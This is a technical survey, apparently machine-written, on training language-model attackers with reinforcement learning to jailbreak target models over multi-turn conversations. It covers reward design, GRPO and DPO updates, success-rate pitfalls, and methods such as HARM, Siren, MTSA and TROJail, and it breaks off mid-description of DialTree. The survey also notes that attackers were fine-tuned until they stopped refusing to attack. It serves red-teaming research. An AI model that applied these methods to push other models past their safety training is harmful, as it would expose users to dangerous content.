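# Reinforcement learning of multi-turn jailbreak attackers

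## How attacking through conversation becomes a training problem

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. It can fit into one message or unfold over a conversation, in which the attacker opens with something harmless and works toward the forbidden request as the model answers. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find weaknesses before somebody else does. The term comes from the US military, which used the practice in 1960s Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which testers search an AI system methodically for dangerous abilities, harmful outputs and threats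 to infrastructure.

People first wrote these attacks by hand, and many still do. Anthropic released 38,961 human-written attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). But writing attacks by hand is slow and covers only what the writers think of. The alternative is to train one language model, the attacker, to talk another, the target, into breaking its rules. The attacker learns from the outcomes of its attempts.

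### From prompted attackers to trained ones

The idea goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One model wrote a question, a target chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered it, and a classifier estimated whether the answer was offensive. Later work kept these three parts. At first, the researchers only prompted the attacking model to list questions to ask someone, and 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive reply. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's score as the reward. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, an early case of the collapse onto a few tactics discussed in a later section.

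That attacker could aim for any offensive reply, which is easier than extracting an answer to one particular harmful request. Later single-prompt attackers had more specific aims. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel and colleagues gave the attacker a goal for each attack and added a reward for variety. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) brought in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the learning method used to train most of the multi-turn attackers below.

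A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model with instructions. In Crescendo and GOAT, two well-known multi-turn systems, the designers write strategies for escalating over several messages, and a capable model carries them out. The model's weights never change, so it doesn't improve from one attempt to the next. A trained attacker's weights are updated after each batch of attempts, so its strategy comes from what worked in earlier attempts.

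In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared their trained attackers with several models whose safety training had been undone, and found that removing refusals did not automatically make a model good at attacking. Exploiting a target's weaknesses seems to require separate training. That training can produce strong results even against recent models. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained attackers directly against four heavily safeguarded models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, a single attempt succeeded for 59.6% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test collection.

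### The training loop

One attempt, from the first message to success or the turn limit, is a dialogue. It runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a harmful request from a fixed collection. AdvBench, with 520 requests, is the usual choice.
2. The attacker reads the request and writes a message to the target.
3. The target replies. Its weights stay fixed throughout training.
4. A judge, which is another language model or a classifier, scores how far the reply fulfils the original request.
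5. The attacker reads the reply and writes its next message, and the cycle repeats until a reply scores above a threshold or the turns run out.

After several dialogues on the same request, the program updates the attacker's weights and moves on.

The judge compares each reply with the original request rather than with the attacker's latest message, so the attacker gets little or no reward when the target answers an innocent question. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) both trained attackers with a limit of five turns. Five is a convenient limit, but the method does not depend on it. *TROJail*'s attacker kept improving when it had more turns at test time than in training, and levelled off at around seven or eight. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop a dialogue as soon as a reply scores above 0.9 out of 1, whereas *MJ* always uses the full number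 of turns.

The attacker has access to the target's text replies but not its weights, so it cannot directly compute how a small change in a message would change the reply's score. Reinforcement learning can train the attacker without that calculation because it needs only attempts and their scores.

### State, action, reward and return

The standard formal description is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in changing circumstances. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) calls it a natural abstraction for attacks with delayed effects. Write $x_0$ for the harmful request, $x_t$ for the attacker's message at turn $t$, and $y_t$ for the target's reply. In the version of Park and colleagues:

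- The **state** is everything the attacker has in front of it before it writes: $s_t = (x_0, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$. At the first turn this is the request alone.
- The **action** is the attacker's whole next message, $a_t = x_t$. The attacker's policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, gives the probability of each possible message in that state, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
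- The **reward** is the judge's score for the reply, $r_t = \text{judge}(x_0, y_t)$. Park and colleagues let it run from −1 to 1 and reserve −1 for turns where the attacker itself refuses to write an attack, a leftover of its own safety training.
- The **return** is the sum of the rewards over the dialogue, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t$, where $T$ is the number of turns. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Park and colleagues set it to 1, so that a success at turn five is worth as much as one at turn one.

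Each new state is the previous state plus the attacker's message and the target's reply. The target is therefore part of the environment, like the board and the opponent when a chess program trains. *Robust Critics* (2026) uses the same process with the roles reversed, so the defended model acts and its conversation partner is part of the environment. The defender cannot see its partner's intent and must update its guess every turn. An attacker has a similar problem, since it can learn the target's limits only from the replies.

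The definition lets the designer choose the rewards. Many attackers receive zero reward on every turn except the last, so the return is the score of the final reply. This is called a dialogue-level or outcome reward, written $R$ below.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Policy-gradient learning is a formal kind of trial and error. The attacker samples some messages, the judge scores what came of them, and the update makes the messages that did better than expected more probable and the others less so. In symbols, the weights move in the direction

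$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make message $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the message did than some baseline. The update raises the message's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

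So everything turns on the baseline. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second neural network to predict how well things should go from each state. GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning, does without that network. It has the model attempt the same problem several times (64 times per question, in that project) and uses the group's own average as the baseline. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$,

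$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the group's scores and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

Two further terms limit the update. One caps how much the training objective can improve from changing the probability of any piece of text in a single update. The other penalises the attacker for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which helps keep its messages fluent.

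Suppose a judge scores four dialogues on the same request 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the messages in the first and fourth dialogues more likely and those in the second and third less likely. In the simplest multi-turn version, every message in a dialogue receives that dialogue's advantage. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called broadcasting, before changing it.

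If only the first dialogue succeeds, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so that dialogue gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A success therefore has more weight when it is rare. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which produces larger advantages for problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

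### When every attempt fails

If all four dialogues fail, every score equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, and other implementations get the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Either way, the group contributes nothing to the update. Four identical scores give no information about which failure was more promising. Four successes are equally uninformative, but the attacker has less to learn in that case.

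The sparse reward problem is worst at the start of training or against a well-defended target. An attacker that succeeds one time in ten will fail all four dialogues of a group about 66% of the time. Even a group with one success gives an unreliable training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and successes are rare, the part of the update that comes from success is noisy because it depends on very few samples, often one.

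One remedy is to sample more. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, discards groups in which every attempt got the same result and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of attempts for a closely related procedure, which retries a single problem until it has produced both a success and a failure. With success probability $p$, that number is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, or about 10 at a success rate of 10% and about 100 at 1%. Each attempt by a multi-turn attacker is a dialogue of perhaps five messages and five replies, plus the judge's work, whereas an attempt at a maths problem is a single answer. Resampling also doesn't help if the attacker never succeeds.

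Graded scores are another way to get a training signal when every attempt fails. If the judge gives partial marks, four failures will rarely tie exactly, and the attacker can learn from the least bad of them. However, GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.02, 0, 0, 0.02 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 1. A trivial difference between two refusals can then affect training as much as the difference between a refusal and a full success. Partial marks are therefore only as useful as the judge's fine distinctions are reliable, which a later section discusses.

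### Counting successes

Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. The number depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. ASR@k counts a request as broken if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. When the attempts are independent and each has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

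An attacker with a 50% chance of success on each attempt scores 50% at $k = 1$ and 87.5% at $k = 3$, without the attacker improving.

The formula holds for each request separately, so applying it to a published average can overstate the success rate over several tries. If a target always complies with half the requests and never with the other half, its ASR@1 and ASR@3 are both 50%. When the average ASR@1 is 50%, three independent tries give an ASR@3 of at most 87.5%, and they reach that only if every request is equally hard.

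Comparisons between jailbreak methods can be badly misleading when the methods get different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31. The first had been allowed the best of 392 replies per request, the second a single reply. With 392 replies, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once 98% of the time. They also put 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. They note that some of the requests were mild enough that answering them was no great failing. Even so, the plain requests outscored most of the jailbreaks that an earlier study had tried on that model, which scored below 0.6 with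 a similar number of tries.

Multi-turn attacks can also be scored more leniently by counting a harmful reply at any turn as a success, instead of judging only the last reply. Park and colleagues report results for the same attacker under both a lenient and a strict measure. On HarmBench, its success rate against Llama-3.1-8B is 99.5% when it gets three attempts and a harmful reply at any of five turns counts. The rate is 73.2% when it gets one attempt and only the last reply counts. Against Gemma-2-9B, the two rates are 94.5% and 56.4%.

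ASR@k is still a reasonable measure, because a real adversary can try again, and a developer who wants to know whether a determined one would succeed should allow for several attempts. But it is a poor basis for comparing two attackers unless both had the same number of attempts, turn limit and criterion for success.

### What conversation adds

Almost everything so far would apply to an attacker that sends a single message. Conversation brings two complications. The first is delay, which makes it hard to determine how much each turn contributed, a problem called credit assignment. Xiong and colleagues tracked the judge's score turn by turn and found that in successful dialogues it rose sharply only at the final turn. The judge had scored the earlier messages like small talk, although some of them had helped set up the final one. Broadcasting an outcome reward gives those messages credit,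 but it gives every message in the dialogue the same credit. If the first dialogue in the worked example contained a pointless third message, that message would get +1 along with the rest. If the second dialogue was going well until a clumsy fifth message, the four good messages before it would get −1. Over enough dialogues such errors tend to average out, since a pointless message should turn up in failures about as often as in successes. But this may take a great many dialogues, and each one requires a full conversation.

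The target's replies also change what comes next. In a 2022 experiment, Perez and colleagues had attackers that were prompted rather than trained hold conversations of up to eight messages a side. Across 4,000 dialogues per method, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and one offensive reply made further ones more likely. Refusals can also affect later replies, because in an ordinary chat the target processes the whole transcript before each answer, including any requests it has already refused. A message therefore affects both the immediate reply and the attacker's position in the next turn, and it can improve one while worsening the other.

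Multi-turn dialogue also disrupts the comparison GRPO depends on. Its baseline makes sense because all the attempts in a group start from the same place, but four dialogues on one request share only that request. By the third turn, the target may have refused in one dialogue and given a friendly page of background in another. The attacker's third messages then respond to different situations, and there is no obvious common standard for comparing them.

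## First view: reward each message by the reply it draws

Turn-level optimisation makes the attacker's messages comparable by pausing the conversation at some turn, having the attacker write several candidates for its next message, and sending each one to the target separately. The candidates share a history, so differences in the replies come from the messages, apart from some randomness in the target. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the message that drew the most harmful reply.

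Because the attacker gets a score at every turn, even a failed dialogue can contain useful comparisons. Collecting these comparisons also takes few exchanges with the target. Two candidates at each of five turns require ten exchanges and give five comparisons, whereas a GRPO group of four five-turn dialogues requires twenty exchanges and gives no training signal if all four fail. Researchers can then train on the comparisons much as they would on any fixed set of examples, which tends to be more stable than reinforcement learning on fresh attempts.

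Planning several turns ahead may not always matter much either. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained to get another AI agent past its guardrails. On the hardest tasks, its success rate peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. In both cases it settled on short messages of about 70 tokens (word fragments). If one well-chosen message accounts for most of the attacker's success, rewarding messages individually loses little. But three turns leave little room for planning, so the result may not carry over to longer conversations.

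### From candidates to training

Xiong and colleagues describe the usual procedure as follows.

1. The attacker writes $K$ candidate messages for turn $t$, all from the same history $s_t$.
2. The target replies to each candidate.
3. The judge scores each reply against the original request.
4. The training program ranks the candidates by score and updates the attacker toward the best.

The simplest update is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the attacker to imitate the top candidate and discards the rest. The attacker learns nothing from the discarded messages, and it is trained to copy the best of $K$ candidates even when all of them are poor.

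Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the losers too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it to train models on people's choices between two answers. For an attacker, each training example consists of a history $s$, a preferred message $x^w$ and a rejected message $x^l$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

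Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the attacker from before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ controls how close the attacker stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred message and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. Pairs that the attacker still ranks wrongly have more influence on the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

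The formula comes from an ordinary reinforcement learning goal, which is to maximise a reward $r$ while staying close to the reference model. The best policy for that goal is

$$\pi^*(x \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(s,x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(s)$ would mean summing over every possible message, which is impractical. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

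$$r(s,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then assume that $x^w$ beats $x^l$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,x^w) - r(s,x^l))$, which is the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Both messages have the same history, so $Z(s)$ cancels in the subtraction and only the terms in the loss remain. The derivation therefore depends on comparing messages with the same history, which turn-level sampling provides.

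DPO needs no separate reward network and generates no new text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train than the usual reinforcement learning pipeline. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. None of those tasks requires planning over a conversation. The loss also depends only on which message won, not on the margin, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has the same effect as a pair scored 0.03 and 0.02.

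### HARM: the most harmful reply at each turn

In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of this approach, HARM, which they built from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They first trained the attacker to imitate the human side of Anthropic's published red-teaming dialogues. Then at each round they sampled several messages, had the target answer them all, and kept the message whose answer got the worst score from a safety model. They fine-tuned the attacker on the selected messages, mixed with the human data. They chose rejection sampling over PPO because running full conversations throughout training took too long.

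Zhang and colleagues measured success by the flipping rate, the share of dialogues in which the safety score drops by at least a set amount between one reply and the next. Rejection sampling raised this rate against all three targets used in training, and raised it more against targets that had been harder to attack, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo given attack instructions did better than the attacker trained only by imitation but worse than the one trained with rejection sampling.

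The flipping rate favors a greedy attacker because it counts sudden drops and misses gradual ones. With a threshold of 6, a conversation whose score fell two points at each of four successive turns would not count, although the total drop is 8. The experiment shows that turn-level training improves on imitation, but it doesn't include an attacker trained on how the conversation ends.

### Siren: turn-level labels, whole conversations

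In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) also collected feedback at every turn, but used it to choose training data. They wrote a few examples in which a harmful request is split into a series of less conspicuous questions, and had a language model produce more. They put these questions to GPT-4o, and a language model labelled each reply harmful or harmless. When any reply was harmful, they kept every attacker message up to that point, including openings that had drawn harmless replies. They first trained the attacker to imitate these messages, then trained it further with DPO.

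A weaker model, Baichuan-13B, wrote the rejected messages for DPO, and many were badly formatted, not in English or ineffective. They weren't chosen by ranking several candidates by the harm they caused. This stage therefore taught the attacker to prefer messages from successful conversations to a weak model's attempts, which is much coarser than teaching it which of two good messages draws the more harmful reply. Xiong and colleagues class Siren as turn-level optimisation, but Park and colleagues call its training signal sequence-level, which better fits how Zhao and Zhang selected their data.

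Siren's attackers had 7 or 8 billion parameters and usually took three turns, with a fourth if needed. On AdvBench requests, the best success rates were 90% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 70% against GPT-4o, while no version exceeded 32% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. The criterion for success was generous because the GPT-4 judge received only the target's reply and decided whether it contained anything potentially harmful. A reply could therefore count as a success without fulfilling the request.

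Zhao and Zhang also tested the two training stages separately on 50 requests. The full method succeeded 86% of the time against both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Imitation alone succeeded 68% and 58% of the time, respectively, and DPO alone 52% and 48%. Both stages helped, but because of where the rejected messages came from, the gain from DPO is not evidence that rewarding immediate harm works.

### The short-sightedness objection

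Xiong and colleagues call turn-level optimisation "inherently myopic". A harmless opening may make the target more likely to comply later, yet the reply to that opening scores low. Suppose a blunt opening draws a reply scored 0.2 but makes the target more likely to refuse later, so that only 10% of such dialogues succeed. A harmless opening draws a reply scored 0, but 60% of its dialogues succeed. Turn-level training gives the blunt opening more reward, even though it leads to fewer successful attacks.

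In symbols, it maximises the immediate reward $r_t$, whereas the attacker's eventual success depends on

$$Q^\pi(s_t, x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid s_t, x_t, \pi\right],$$

the expected final reward if the attacker sends $x_t$ and then continues with its current policy $\pi$.

A low score for an opening does no damage by itself, because training compares openings only with each other. If every candidate draws a harmless reply, they all score about the same. Training suffers when a worse opening scores higher than a better one, or when the ranking depends on tiny differences between harmless replies. The second problem could be common, since the judge's score barely changes before the last turn in successful dialogues.

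Xiong and colleagues tested how an early message affects the outcome by inserting extra messages at the start or middle of existing dialogues. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average final score above that of the unaltered dialogues, but very harmful ones pushed it well below. Immediate harm is therefore a useful guide only up to a point, after which it becomes misleading. But the experiment doesn't show how often greedy training would go wrong, because the target refused the most extreme messages outright, and a turn-level reward would score those low anyway.

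The objection applies most directly to HARM, but only to its later messages, because its opening questions come from a prepared collection. Siren partly avoids the problem because harmless openings stay in its training data when they lead to a harmful reply. But like broadcasting, it treats every message in a successful conversation as a good example, including any that contributed nothing.

### Whether MTSA's future reward solves the problem

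Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacker and a target in alternation, rewarding both models' messages according to how the conversation ended. Later descriptions of this method conflict. Xiong and colleagues group it with methods that maximise the harm of the next reply. Park and colleagues' comparison of attackers lists it as giving indirect credit for future results, but elsewhere they describe the future reward as a way to align the target.

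For the attacker, they take a turn in an existing dialogue, sample an alternative message, and let the conversation run to its end. The message whose conversation ends with the higher reward becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. The attacker's reward combines a safety classifier's estimate that the content is unsafe with a bonus for variety. The target learns from pairs of replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same history, through a different loss:

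$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right] - \left[R - R'\right]\right)^2.$$

Here $R$ and $R'$ are the final rewards of the two conversations, based on safety and helpfulness. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the target before the update, and $\eta$ sets how far the update may move the target. This loss uses the size of the difference between the two rewards, while the attacker's DPO loss uses only which reward was higher.

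The idea comes from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which studied ordinary assistants. The paper shows that when two conversations share a history up to some turn, the difference between their final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in $Q^\pi$ between the two messages sent at that turn. So on average, a harmless opening gets credit for the successes that follow it.

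A single pair of conversations is a noisy estimate of which message is better, though. If one message leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one conversation scored 0 or 1, the worse message scores higher 16% of the time, the better one 36%, and they tie the rest of the time. Looking ahead also takes more exchanges per comparison. With five turns, playing one full dialogue and then an alternative from a random turn to the end takes eight exchanges on average, while the greedy method takes two.

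Gao and colleagues tested the approach on five-turn conversations with a simulated user. GPT-4 preferred their model's replies to the original model's 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% when they applied the same update only to the last turn. The last-turn figure fell to 51.5% when the earlier turns came from a stored dataset rather than the model's own conversations. This drawback of ready-made data could also affect an attacker like Siren's, which learns from conversations it didn't conduct. However, the models tested were helpful assistants, not attackers, and the gain from looking ahead was small.

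Guo and colleagues' own attack results are promising but don't isolate the future reward. They tested on 200 AdvBench requests and counted only replies to which GPT-4o gave the maximum harm score. Averaged over six targets, the attacker's success rate rose from 58.1% after one round of training to 63.9% after three, while the best rival method reached 53.4%. Most of the improvement came on GPT-3.5, Vicuna-7B and Zephyr-7B, with gains of at most two points on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Training worked on the other side too. The final attacker's success rate against Zephyr-7B fell from 74.5% to 23.5% after that target's three rounds. (Later comparisons, covered in a separate section, use Siren and MTSA as baselines.)

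The future reward addresses the short-sightedness objection in principle, because it ranks an opening by the conversation that follows. We don't yet know whether it makes the attacker plan better, because Guo and colleagues compared their training algorithm with alternatives only for the target and didn't train an otherwise identical attacker on immediate rewards. The attacker's improvement could also come from extra practice or the variety bonus. When they let the final attacker continue for eight turns, the average harmfulness of the replies peaked at the third turn and then declined. They attribute this to a strategy built around effective attacks in the first few turns and to the model's difficulty planning longer ones.

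## Second view: reward the conversation by how it ends

MTSA's future reward ranks a message by how its conversation ends, but the attacker still learns from pairs of messages. Dialogue-level optimisation doesn't use pairs. The attacker completes each conversation, the judge scores the last reply, and that score becomes the reward for everything the attacker wrote. In the earlier example of two openings, this favours the harmless one, because 60% of its dialogues succeed, compared with 10% for the blunt one. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance what a good opening looks like.

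Judging also becomes easier, because the judge only has to recognise a fulfilled request, whereas turn-level training requires it to rank replies that may all be more or less harmless.

The outcome reward works well even on its own. He and colleagues used only this reward to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, against each of three targets. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rose from 29.0% to 72.4%. The same classifier supplied the reward and the test scores, so some of that gain may come from fitting the classifier, which a later section discusses.

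### One score for every message

The usual training method is a multi-turn version of GRPO. The attacker holds $G$ separate dialogues on one request, and dialogue $i$ gets an advantage $A_i$ by comparison with the group's average, as in the earlier worked example. For each message, Xiong and colleagues then compute

$$L_{i,t}=\min\left[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right].$$

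The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of message $t$ under the attacker's current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how far this ratio may move from 1 before clipping, the cap on each update described earlier, applies. The advantage $A_i$ has no subscript $t$ because broadcasting gives every message in a dialogue the same advantage. The training program averages $L_{i,t}$ over the turns of each dialogue and then over the group, subtracts the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and maximises the result.

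Averaging within each dialogue reinforces messages more strongly when success comes quickly, although the reward itself doesn't depend on speed. Dialogues end as soon as a reply passes the success threshold, so successful ones can be short. Each message has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn success and 1/5 in a five-turn success, so with equal advantages, the update reinforces each message in the shorter dialogue two and a half times as strongly.

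The main drawback of broadcasting is that one late score has to guide many decisions, as the earlier example of a pointless message showed. *T2SPO* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that carry out tasks, where a redundant search gets as much credit as the successful purchase that follows it.

Such errors average out over many dialogues. For a message that has no effect on the outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = 0,$$

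but in any one batch the updates don't cancel exactly, and what remains is noise. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) analyses this cost for agents in general, and finds that routine turns add variance to the update without adding expected signal. Suppose only one turn in five affects the result, and each turn contributes an equal and unrelated amount of noise. The full update then has five times the variance of an update on the important turn alone, so the attacker needs about five times as many dialogues to learn equally reliably.

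### TROJail's search for earlier signals

TROJail keeps the outcome reward and adds two smaller rewards for intermediate turns. Xiong and colleagues first released it in December 2025 as RL-MTJail, and published it in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. They needed a sign of progress that appears before the dialogue ends. The judge's score is a poor sign because in successful dialogues it jumps only at the last turn, so they ran two preliminary experiments to find a better one.

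One was the insertion experiment from the previous section, in which moderately harmful messages raised the average final score and very harmful ones lowered it. Xiong and colleagues took messages from dialogues by ActorAttack, a prompted attacker, and sorted them into six levels by the replies they had drawn. The first five levels covered harm scores from 0 up to 0.9, and the sixth held messages that the target had refused. They inserted one message at the start or midpoint of each of 50 other dialogues, kept the remaining attacker messages unchanged, and replayed the conversation against Llama-3.1-8B.

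They conclude that moderate harm helps and excessive harm triggers the target's safety training. However, the sixth level consists of the messages that had caused refusals, so it differs from the lower levels in more than harm. A drop at that level shows only that refusals hurt the attack. The experiment may also overstate the damage from a single bad message, because the replayed attacker couldn't change course after a refusal, as a real one could.

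In the other experiment, Xiong and colleagues took Siren's dialogues with four targets and measured how close the targets' replies came in meaning to the harmful request. They used a small language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with more similar meanings. The replies moved steadily closer to the request from turn to turn in successful dialogues, but not in failed ones.

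This pattern gives the attacker feedback at every turn, but it doesn't prove that steady progress causes success. The last reply in a successful dialogue fulfils the request, so it is bound to be close to the request in meaning. Siren's training data also split harmful requests into a series of smaller questions, which would tend to bring the replies closer to the request step by step. An attacker that used other tactics might succeed without producing this pattern.

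### From patterns to process rewards

Each experiment led to one process reward. The harm reward for message $x_t$ is

$$r_{\text{harm}}(x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target refuses,} \\ \text{judge}(x_0, y_t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

During training, the target classifies its own reply as a refusal or not. Xiong and colleagues call this reward "over-harm penalization", although it is never negative. A refusal gets a reward of zero, which is close to what a good judge would give it anyway.

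The relevance reward uses the embeddings, written $e(\cdot)$:

$$r_{\text{rel}}(x_t) = \frac{t}{T}\,\cos\left(e(x_0), e(y_t)\right).$$

The factor $t/T$ gives closeness five times as much weight at the last of five turns as at the first. An attacker therefore loses little reward by starting far from the subject, but loses more if it stays there.

To combine these with the outcome reward, the training program takes the following steps.

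1. It adds the two process rewards at each turn.
2. It subtracts the average over all turns of all dialogues in the group and divides by the standard deviation.
3. For each message, it adds up these normalised values from that turn to the end of the dialogue. This gives the process advantage, $A^{\text{proc}}_{i,t}$.
4. It adds a tenth of the process advantage to the outcome advantage: $A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.1\,A^{\text{proc}}_{i,t}$.

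The idea of adding a turn-level advantage to the outcome advantage comes from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025).

Process rewards matter most when every attempt fails. Suppose a group has two dialogues of three turns each and both final scores are zero, so the outcome advantages are zero too. In the first dialogue, the combined process rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, as the replies come closer to the request. In the second, they stay at 0.1. After all four steps, the messages in the first dialogue get advantages of +0.20, +0.26 and +0.20, and those in the second get −0.20, −0.13 and −0.07. Both opening messages earned a process reward of 0.1, but they get advantages with opposite signs because the sum in step 3 includes later turns.

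### What the process rewards contribute

Xiong and colleagues tested the rewards separately, with Qwen2.5-3B as the attacker, Gemma-2-9B as the target, and three attempts per request. They averaged the results over HarmBench and two other collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench.

| Rewards used | Success rate against Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65.39% |
| Outcome and harm | 75.50% |
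| Outcome and relevance | 70.43% |
| All three | 77.75% |

The harm reward alone adds 10.1 points and the relevance reward alone adds 5.0, but together they add 12.4. Their effects overlap, so the relevance reward adds only 2.3 points when added to the harm reward. The exception is JailbreakBench, where the relevance reward alone did slightly better than the harm reward alone. That collection had only 55 requests after Xiong and colleagues removed duplicates, so one request changes the success rate by almost two points.

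Gemma was also the target where process rewards helped most. The next table compares, on each target, an attacker with only the outcome reward, one with a learned process reward, and TROJail. For the learned process reward, a second model learns from the final results to score parts of the conversation, so nobody has to design the intermediate rewards by hand.

| Target | Outcome only | With learned process reward | TROJail |
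|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.0% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

TROJail performs best overall, but its advantage over the plain outcome reward ranges from 12 points on Gemma to almost nothing on Qwen. The learned reward nearly matches it on three targets and hurts performance on Llama. Qwen has little room for improvement, but TROJail gains only 1.4 points even on Llama, which has more.

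He and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained TROJail themselves. Across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it succeeded 70.0% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 72.4% for their attacker trained on the outcome alone. TROJail was about 5 points ahead on gpt-oss-20b but more than 10 behind on Llama. They were promoting a competing method and may have missed settings that matter, so this doesn't overturn the original results, but it does make it hard to assume that these two process rewards help in general.

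### DialTree: conversations that branch

In DialTree, the attacker gets more information from the outcome reward by exploring several continuations of the same conversation. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) introduced DialTree in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, which appeared at ICLR 2026.

The attacker, built on Llama-3.1-8B, writes some private reasoning before each message. The target sees only the message. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on 397 example conversations, since otherwise it often refused to attack. Reinforcement learning then used 500 harmful requests and a very small target, Llama-3.2-1B. For each request:

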